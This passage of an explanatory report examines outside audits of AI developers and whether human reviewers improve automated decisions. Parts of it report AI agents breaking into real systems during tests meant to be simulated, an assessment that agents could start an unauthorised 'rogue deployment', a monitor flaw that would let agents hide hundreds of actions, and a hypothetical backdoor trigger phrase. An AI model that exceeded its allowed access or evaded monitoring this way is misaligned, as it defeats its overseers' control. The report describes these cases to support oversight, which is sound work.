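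Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he promised a company report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy, along with new steps to strengthen security. If those steps go beyond what Anthropic had already planned, METR's review will have helped change the company's safeguards as well as its claims.

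### Preparing for the reviewer

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

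Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine, which turned up no further incidents as serious as the first four. Anthropic might have noticed the missing transcripts eventually, but preparing for an outsider exposed the gap. Bovens's point that people adjust before a forum judges them applies here, though the improvement was in the company's knowledge of its own models. A count of the faults listed in METR's reviews would not include this effect.

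### Four companies at once

METR's reviews of Anthropic can't show whether other developers have similar problems. In February and March 2026, METR tried a broader assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, with access to the model's written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI agents in its own work.

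METR examined whether these agents had the means to start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it withstand serious efforts to detect and stop it. It expected this to become easier within months.

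The outside testing told the public something about models that only company staff could otherwise study, and the four companies had no right to approve the joint report. But the testing was designed to measure risk at one time, so it isn't evidence that any company improved. Any of the four could also have withdrawn without the public knowing. If companies with bad results do so in future, the industry will look safer than it is.

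METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The results could be compared with the first round's, but the agents will be more capable by then. If METR finds that the agents could evade detection for longer, the companies' safeguards may have got worse or may have improved more slowly than the agents. METR could find out which by testing the old and new safeguards against the same model.

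### Release decisions

METR's reviews of the risk reports mostly came too late to affect a release. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its March review. The November review came 113 days after the date it assessed, and according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models in the meantime. OpenAI's work with AISI began before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but OpenAI describes it as an ongoing collaboration not tied to either launch.

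Governments have had a clearer effect on who can use a model and when. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities, then launched it publicly on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Both companies narrowed access at the government's request, so there is little doubt that an outsider caused the change.

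But the GPT-5.6 restriction was meant to give the government time for testing, not to address a fault that testers had already found. During such a delay, fewer people can misuse or benefit from the model. The model eventually released to the public is better only if the developer uses the time to fix something.

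## How much do access and independence matter?

METR had read the private version of Anthropic's risk report and had permission to publish its view, so it could tell the public that the report understated the pace of Anthropic's research. METR needed access to read material that outsiders can't normally see, and it needed independence, meaning freedom from the developer's influence, to publish what it concluded. By contrast, a developer's own safety staff have plenty of access but little independence, while an academic who tests a public chatbot has a lot of independence but little access.

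### What different kinds of access allow

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by what the auditor can reach. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and study the outputs. That was enough for the Gender Shades audit, and it is enough to measure how often a system fails on a set of test questions or to try to trick it into giving harmful answers.

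Black-box access is much worse for finding rare failures. Suppose someone tampered with a model so that it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵ = 10²⁰ possible phrases, and an auditor who tested a million per second would need about three million years to try them all. Auditors make educated guesses instead, so they tend to miss failures that nobody thought of.

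A black-box auditor also can't study the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone later steals the model without the filter.

White-box access lets an auditor examine the model itself, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The auditor can then calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would make a chosen output more or less likely. Using gradients to search for the five-word phrase works better than trying phrases at random, though the search may still fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to test whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share.

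Outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor could discover through queries alone that the hypothetical hiring tool misses 24% of qualified people with career breaks. The auditor could learn from the training records why it misses them and whether the vendor already knew. Interviews with staff can add information that nobody wrote down.

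Companies have argued that auditors don't need so much access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as studying its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Source code does reveal little about a model whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, but that doesn't justify withholding the weights or the training records.

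Leaks are a better reason for caution about giving auditors access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive. One solution is to let auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy its weights.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* shows that more access lets auditors use more techniques, but it doesn't show that auditors with more access find more faults in practice. Several of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies and benefits from wider access.

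### How much confidence an audit can give

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor accepted on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

AAL-1 matches the best practice of January 2026 and is recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about one system. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model gave no useful help with biological weapons in the agreed tests, assuming that the company supplied the same model it plans to release.

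AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At this level, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's word and looks at the company as a whole. The auditor could then assess broader questions, such as whether the company protects its models from theft and how it decides that a model is safe enough to use internally. An audit of public products alone could miss harm from a model that the company never releases.

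Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. At these levels the auditor would assume even less, and at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company. Below AAL-4, a company might swap models or hide its worst test results without being caught, so even a careful auditor's conclusion depends partly on the company's honesty.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model. They base the scheme on current AI practice and lessons from other industries, not on a trial that compared the levels. Their reasoning is sensible, but we can still only guess how many more faults an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit.

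### Who chooses, who pays and who decides

A developer can influence an audit by choosing the auditor, paying for the work, controlling the method or controlling what the auditor publishes. An auditor free of one kind of influence can still be subject to the other three.

AI companies still mostly choose their own auditors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that experts worry about this at Anthropic and OpenAI. In Gujarat, random assignment of auditors was one of four changes that together cut false reports by about 80%. No AI developer in the cases described here has agreed to anything similar.

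METR relies on donations instead of fees, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so upsetting a company wouldn't cut its income. But METR still depends on companies for access, and a company it upsets can decline to invite it back.

Anthropic's choice of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, raises a different problem. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the developer, so they shouldn't hold its shares or receive funding from it. An evaluator could meet that rule and still have a commercial interest in the result. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI and presumably earns more when they trust the technology. But METR can't examine every company, and Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly.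 A large consultancy could help meet that need, provided it discloses its financial ties.

Control of method means deciding which questions the auditor asks and how. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of using the ones a company has picked. Otherwise, a company can pass an honest audit by choosing criteria that are easy to meet.

If AI companies can decide which audits are published, the public record can be misleading even when every auditor is honest. Suppose outsiders carry out ten audits and four have bad results. If the companies block three of those four, the public sees seven reports, only one of them unfavourable, and the rate of bad results appears to be 14% instead of 40%.

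### Investigators inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research both investigated the attack. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August.

Hugging Face could detect the intrusion from its own systems, but it couldn't have learned from them why the agents broke in. An investigator needs the agents' messages and written reasoning to determine that, and the developer holds both. The developer therefore has some control over how complete the evidence is and how soon it arrives, even if it never interferes with the conclusions. METR had published a proposal in July on what access outsiders would need to investigate such incidents.

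METR and Redwood also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

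OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. A hidden redaction is worse than a visible one because readers can't allow for a gap they don't know about. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators haven't verified the patches.

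### Anthropic's redactions

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, combined unusually deep access with weak control over publication. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and internal analyses. According to thezvi, it also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

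METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

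Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In a statement that ETV Bharat published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that other companies could use them to speed up too, which would make the risks worse.

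That argument is serious because, if METR is right that faster progress increases the danger, publicly explaining how to achieve it could do harm. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed without seeing the redacted material.

METR acknowledges that its report falls short of what it calls "evidence transparency". Much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to combine it. Readers can't assess it or compare it with evidence from other sources, so they have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks is ideal.

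Brundage and colleagues suggest partly solving the problem of confidential material by publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public couldn't check the reasoning, but someone with the power to act could. The blogger thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full METR report, by subpoena if necessary.

### Employee-level access, promised and delivered

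On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI said it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. KSL notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. A company that chooses a weak auditor therefore probably risks damage to its reputation more than a legal penalty.

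In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish during negotiations over the details, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators might later take what they had learned to a rival. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

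Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly challenge those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

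METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

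The embedded evaluators' terms are clearly better than those of the November assessment, which METR began before Amodei's pledge and which McCandlish describes as separate. The new terms will really be tested when METR wants to publish something commercially sensitive. If "model architecture" covers most technical explanations of why a model is improving, the narrow categories will be broader than they sound.

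OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results), and will test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
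- Goodfire will analyse the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and talk only to employees OpenAI authorises, though they can suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data just because it looks bad.

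Apollo's publication terms allow it to publish two reports and explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it harder to use an employee's warning about a problem that left no written record.

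Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might deter an employee from complaining about a manager.

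OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to embed them voluntarily. But OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord instead of Altman's earlier pledge, which Mowshowitz interprets as a retreat from the stronger commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role closely resembles contract work. Helping OpenAI debug its models could make them more reliable, but it gives the public less assurance than an assessment written for outsiders.

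| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | A broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose |
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Overall conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |
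| METR as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its own assessments; Anthropic can redact only narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Agreed claims, models and periods, plus authorised staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |

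### Does more access lead to better findings?

METR's acceleration assessment is good evidence that access can change an auditor's answer. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times the earlier rate with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Someone who looked only at public models could have argued that ability had jumped once, with no lasting acceleration.

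The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within METR's margin of error, so the unreleased models may have changed the estimate without making it more accurate. It is more revealing that, as METR received more detailed information, it changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down. If METR had stopped a few weeks earlier, it might have published a different answer, and it isn't confident in its current one.

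In March 2026, METR reported that it had found new flaws in Anthropic's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing. METR and Redwood also found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. The evaluators needed access to find these flaws, because nobody can properly test an internal system from outside the company. But neither case shows how much their independence contributed, because the companies' own staff might have found the same flaws if they had spent as long looking.

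The evidence for independence comes mostly from other industries. In AI, METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which chose it and controls its access, so those two kinds of dependence don't always silence an auditor. This is weaker evidence about auditors in general, because METR has a reputation to protect and doesn't need Anthropic's money. A firm that depends on audit fees may behave differently. It would also be hard to tell from published reports whether auditors had softened their conclusions to keep a client.

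Developers could measure the value of access fairly cheaply by planting known faults in copies of a model, randomly assigning audit teams to different levels of access, and counting how many faults each team finds. Testing independence would be harder, because developers would have to let someone else choose some of their auditors and then publish whatever those auditors found.

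## Does a human reviewer make automated decisions more accurate?

European laws on AI, data protection and platform work all rely on human reviewers to catch a system's mistakes in individual cases. Review makes the final decisions more accurate if the reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, though it leaves the software unchanged.

### When overriding helps

Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, which removes 40, but also overrides 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45. The final decisions contain 105 errors, slightly more than without the review, even though the reviewer was eight times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one.

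Let e be the share of cases the system gets wrong, h the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f.

Equivalently, e must be greater than f ÷ (h + f). For the reviewer in the example, that is 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 11%. If the system were wrong 30% of the time, the same reviewer would remove 120 errors and add 35. If it were wrong 2% of the time, they would remove 8 errors and add 49. So as a system improves, its reviewers have to become more selective to avoid adding more errors than they remove.

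The condition counts every error equally, which is often a mistake. If the 40 corrected errors were wrongful refusals that would have left families without money, and the 45 new ones were small overpayments, the review was probably worth having. The condition also assumes that h and f are fixed, but a reviewer who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them, so h may fall as e falls.

### How people and AI perform together

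*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

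The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The second figure therefore approximates the effect of adding a human reviewer to an AI that is better than the reviewer.

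One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time on both tasks. Accuracy rose 17 points on the bird task, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors there (0.17 ÷ 0.27), while the 4-point drop on the hotel reviews means they overrode at least 5% of its right answers (0.04 ÷ 0.73). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. That would explain why review fails on the tasks where people most need the AI's help.

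Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to choose between set options, which is the kind of task most oversight rules concern. They seemed to do better when people were creating something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the results might differ for newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found similar results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Excluding the outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

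This update has some weaknesses. AI agents did almost all of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI alone, so for the rest we can't tell whether the person was adding anything. The papers also had to be peer-reviewed, which takes time, so many of the models in them are probably older than those in use now. Better models probably haven't made review easier, though, because a lower e makes the condition harder to meet.

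Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both did all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in future experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. If those experiments confirm it, an employer might do better to have software check applicants' qualifications and a recruiter judge the interview than to have the recruiter approve the software's overall score.

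### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Laboratory participants usually have little training and little at stake. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, trained workers answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20, using records such as past contact with welfare services. If a child's score for risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

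A glitch caused the tool to read some records as zero, so it displayed the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose real score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The workers seem to have noticed the danger despite the displayed score.

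The recalculated score is also a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove a worker right. But the investigations gave similar results. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that were labelled mandatory only because the score was miscalculated, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation for reasons that came up in the call.

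De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could hear the call and look up the original records, which were still correct. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who had always had a score to look at might not do as well. The study can't show whether that is true, or whether the workers would have improved on a tool that was working properly. Correcting a broken tool is easier because the reviewer has good information that the tool lacks.

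The workers handled many individual cases correctly, but their overrides did not fix the tool, which kept showing wrong scores to other workers. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have spotted the glitch itself if the tool had shown them the values it was using, but that they might also have trusted those values and stopped checking the records.

### Bail judges

Judges in a large city on the US East Coast did much worse. They decide whether to release defendants before trial, using a tool that predicts who will miss a court date or get arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how well the judges did in the 18% of cases where they overrode the tool.

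A strict judge's defendants will commit less misconduct than a lenient judge's simply because fewer of them are free. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release.

Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But cases reach the city's judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released to estimate how people whom strict judges detained would have behaved. This takes some extrapolation, but the researchers tried several methods and got similar results.

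The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to override at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an agency can't identify its good reviewers by counting overrides. The judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to things like mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the bad judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The bad judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*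 (2024), their release rates fell after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, even though that case was unrelated to the next defendants.

Different working conditions help explain the different results. The child-welfare workers had a live call and a full set of records, while the bail judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The research questions also differed. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges could beat a working algorithm, while De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers would notice a malfunction. The same reviewers could be useful during a malfunction and harmful the rest of the time. Whether to keep them would then depend on how often the system breaks and how much damage each failure does.

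### Does it help to make reviewers answerable?

If reviewers go along with a machine because they aren't paying attention, one remedy is to make them answer for their decisions. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that shows how large the problem can be. Eighty students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that told them what to do. The aid failed to mention six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

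Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unmentioned events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, but they gave more correct responses overall (88.7, compared with 83.7 for students without it).

We can calculate h and f from these averages. The aid was wrong in 12 of the 100 events, and the students corrected 5.64 of those, so h was 47%. They got about 5 of the other 88 wrong, so f was just under 6%. Someone who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right, so the students' own judgment added less than one correct response per hundred.

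The research on whether accountability reduces automation bias is old and inconsistent. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported benefits among people who saw themselves as accountable. A thesis by Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect.

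The researchers noticed afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable had behaved differently from the rest. This is weak evidence for a policy, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. But it suggests why the results for pilots and students differ. Pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction may add little, whereas students in a laboratory don't normally answer to anyone.

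*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides evidence from outside the laboratory on judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm when it recommended detaining a high-risk defendant. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

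Voters can blame a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but they never find out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. So public scrutiny gives judges a reason to avoid mistaken releases but not needless detentions. This fits the older finding that people who know what their audience wants tend to shift their judgments towards it.

A recommendation can also protect a reviewer from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge, and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this may be because judges are blamed less for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation. If so, holding reviewers accountable only when they depart from the system's advice would make them agree with it more often without making them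 more accurate. An agency that wants careful review would have to ask reviewers for their reasons whether they follow the advice or reject it, at least in a sample of cases.

### Reviewers and biased advice

Human reviewers are also meant to make decisions fairer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had taken an arithmetic test and played a game that measured whether they paid back money, and participants earned more if they picked applicants who did well.

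Some participants decided alone. Others got advice from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no apparent difference, since participants followed both kinds of AI equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

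Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice, though this loss may be exaggerated because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the AI's accuracy. Participants overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences, such as Germans favouring Germans, so they added their own bias while letting some of the AI's through.

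The stakes were only a few euros, and real recruiters can interview candidates and consult colleagues. But follow-up interviews with 13 professionals don't suggest that real workplaces would fix the problem. They said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports an American experiment in which people's hiring choices also tended to reflect the bias in simulated AI suggestions.

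### Can a reviewer become an excuse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He argues that people mostly can't do what these rules expect of them, but that the rules still make everyone feel safer about using an algorithm. In his view, this makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody should be using, because an agency can point to the official who signs off each decision instead of defending an inaccurate or unfair system, and can avoid blame when something goes wrong.

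The bail and hiring studies support the first part of the argument well, but the child-welfare study is an exception. The second part is harder to test because it concerns what agencies would have done without the rule. The Japanese experiment on nursing care provides some evidence for it, since people trusted an AI-assisted plan more after hearing that a human remained involved.

A study of US immigration detention, *Risk Assessment as Policy*, describes something close to what Green fears. In June 2017, the government's risk tool stopped recommending release and began recommending detention much more often. Officers could still override it, but they became only slightly more likely to do so. Their supervisors partly offset this increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people. Although both officers and supervisors reviewed the tool's recommendations, the change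 in the software largely determined who stayed in detention.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together* connects it to several kinds of fairness, including accountability and empathy. A person who loses a benefit may reasonably want a human to have considered the case, even one who makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a fair point, but only if the official has really considered the case, since approving a decision every few seconds provides neither accuracy nor empathy.

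Another reply is that Green's criticism applies to badly designed oversight. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the driver overseeing it only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to take over. Testing the oversight beforehand would have revealed this problem.

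Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses these criticisms. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. This is better than a rule that only requires a human signature, because a developer whose product gives the overseer 0.2 seconds to review a decision would plainly be breaking Article 14.

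But Article 14 sets no minimum for the errors a reviewer must catch and no limit on the errors they may add. Reviewers can also know about a problem and still fail to avoid it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and followed it anyway. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), by the Centre's own EU Policy Lab, concludes that individual oversight isn't enough. It recommends clear guidelines on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of the results, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

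An organisation could get much of that data by mixing cases with known answers into its reviewers' normal work. Suppose it adds 50 wrong recommendations and 450 right ones, and the reviewers correct 20 of the wrong ones and override 9 of the right ones. Then h is 40% and f is 2%, so review reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 5% of the time (0.02 ÷ 0.42). If the system is wrong in 10% of real cases, the organisation should keep its reviewers. If it is wrong in 3%, they add more errors than they remove, and the organisation would do better to have them review only the cases where the system is least reliable.

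The planted cases should look like ordinary ones, because reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful. They should also contain errors about as rarely as real cases do, since people may look harder when they keep finding mistakes. If the system is very accurate, a usable estimate of h therefore requires thousands of planted cases. Planting cases is much harder for bail or child welfare decisions, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

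## Does a right to contest decisions correct the system or only the case?

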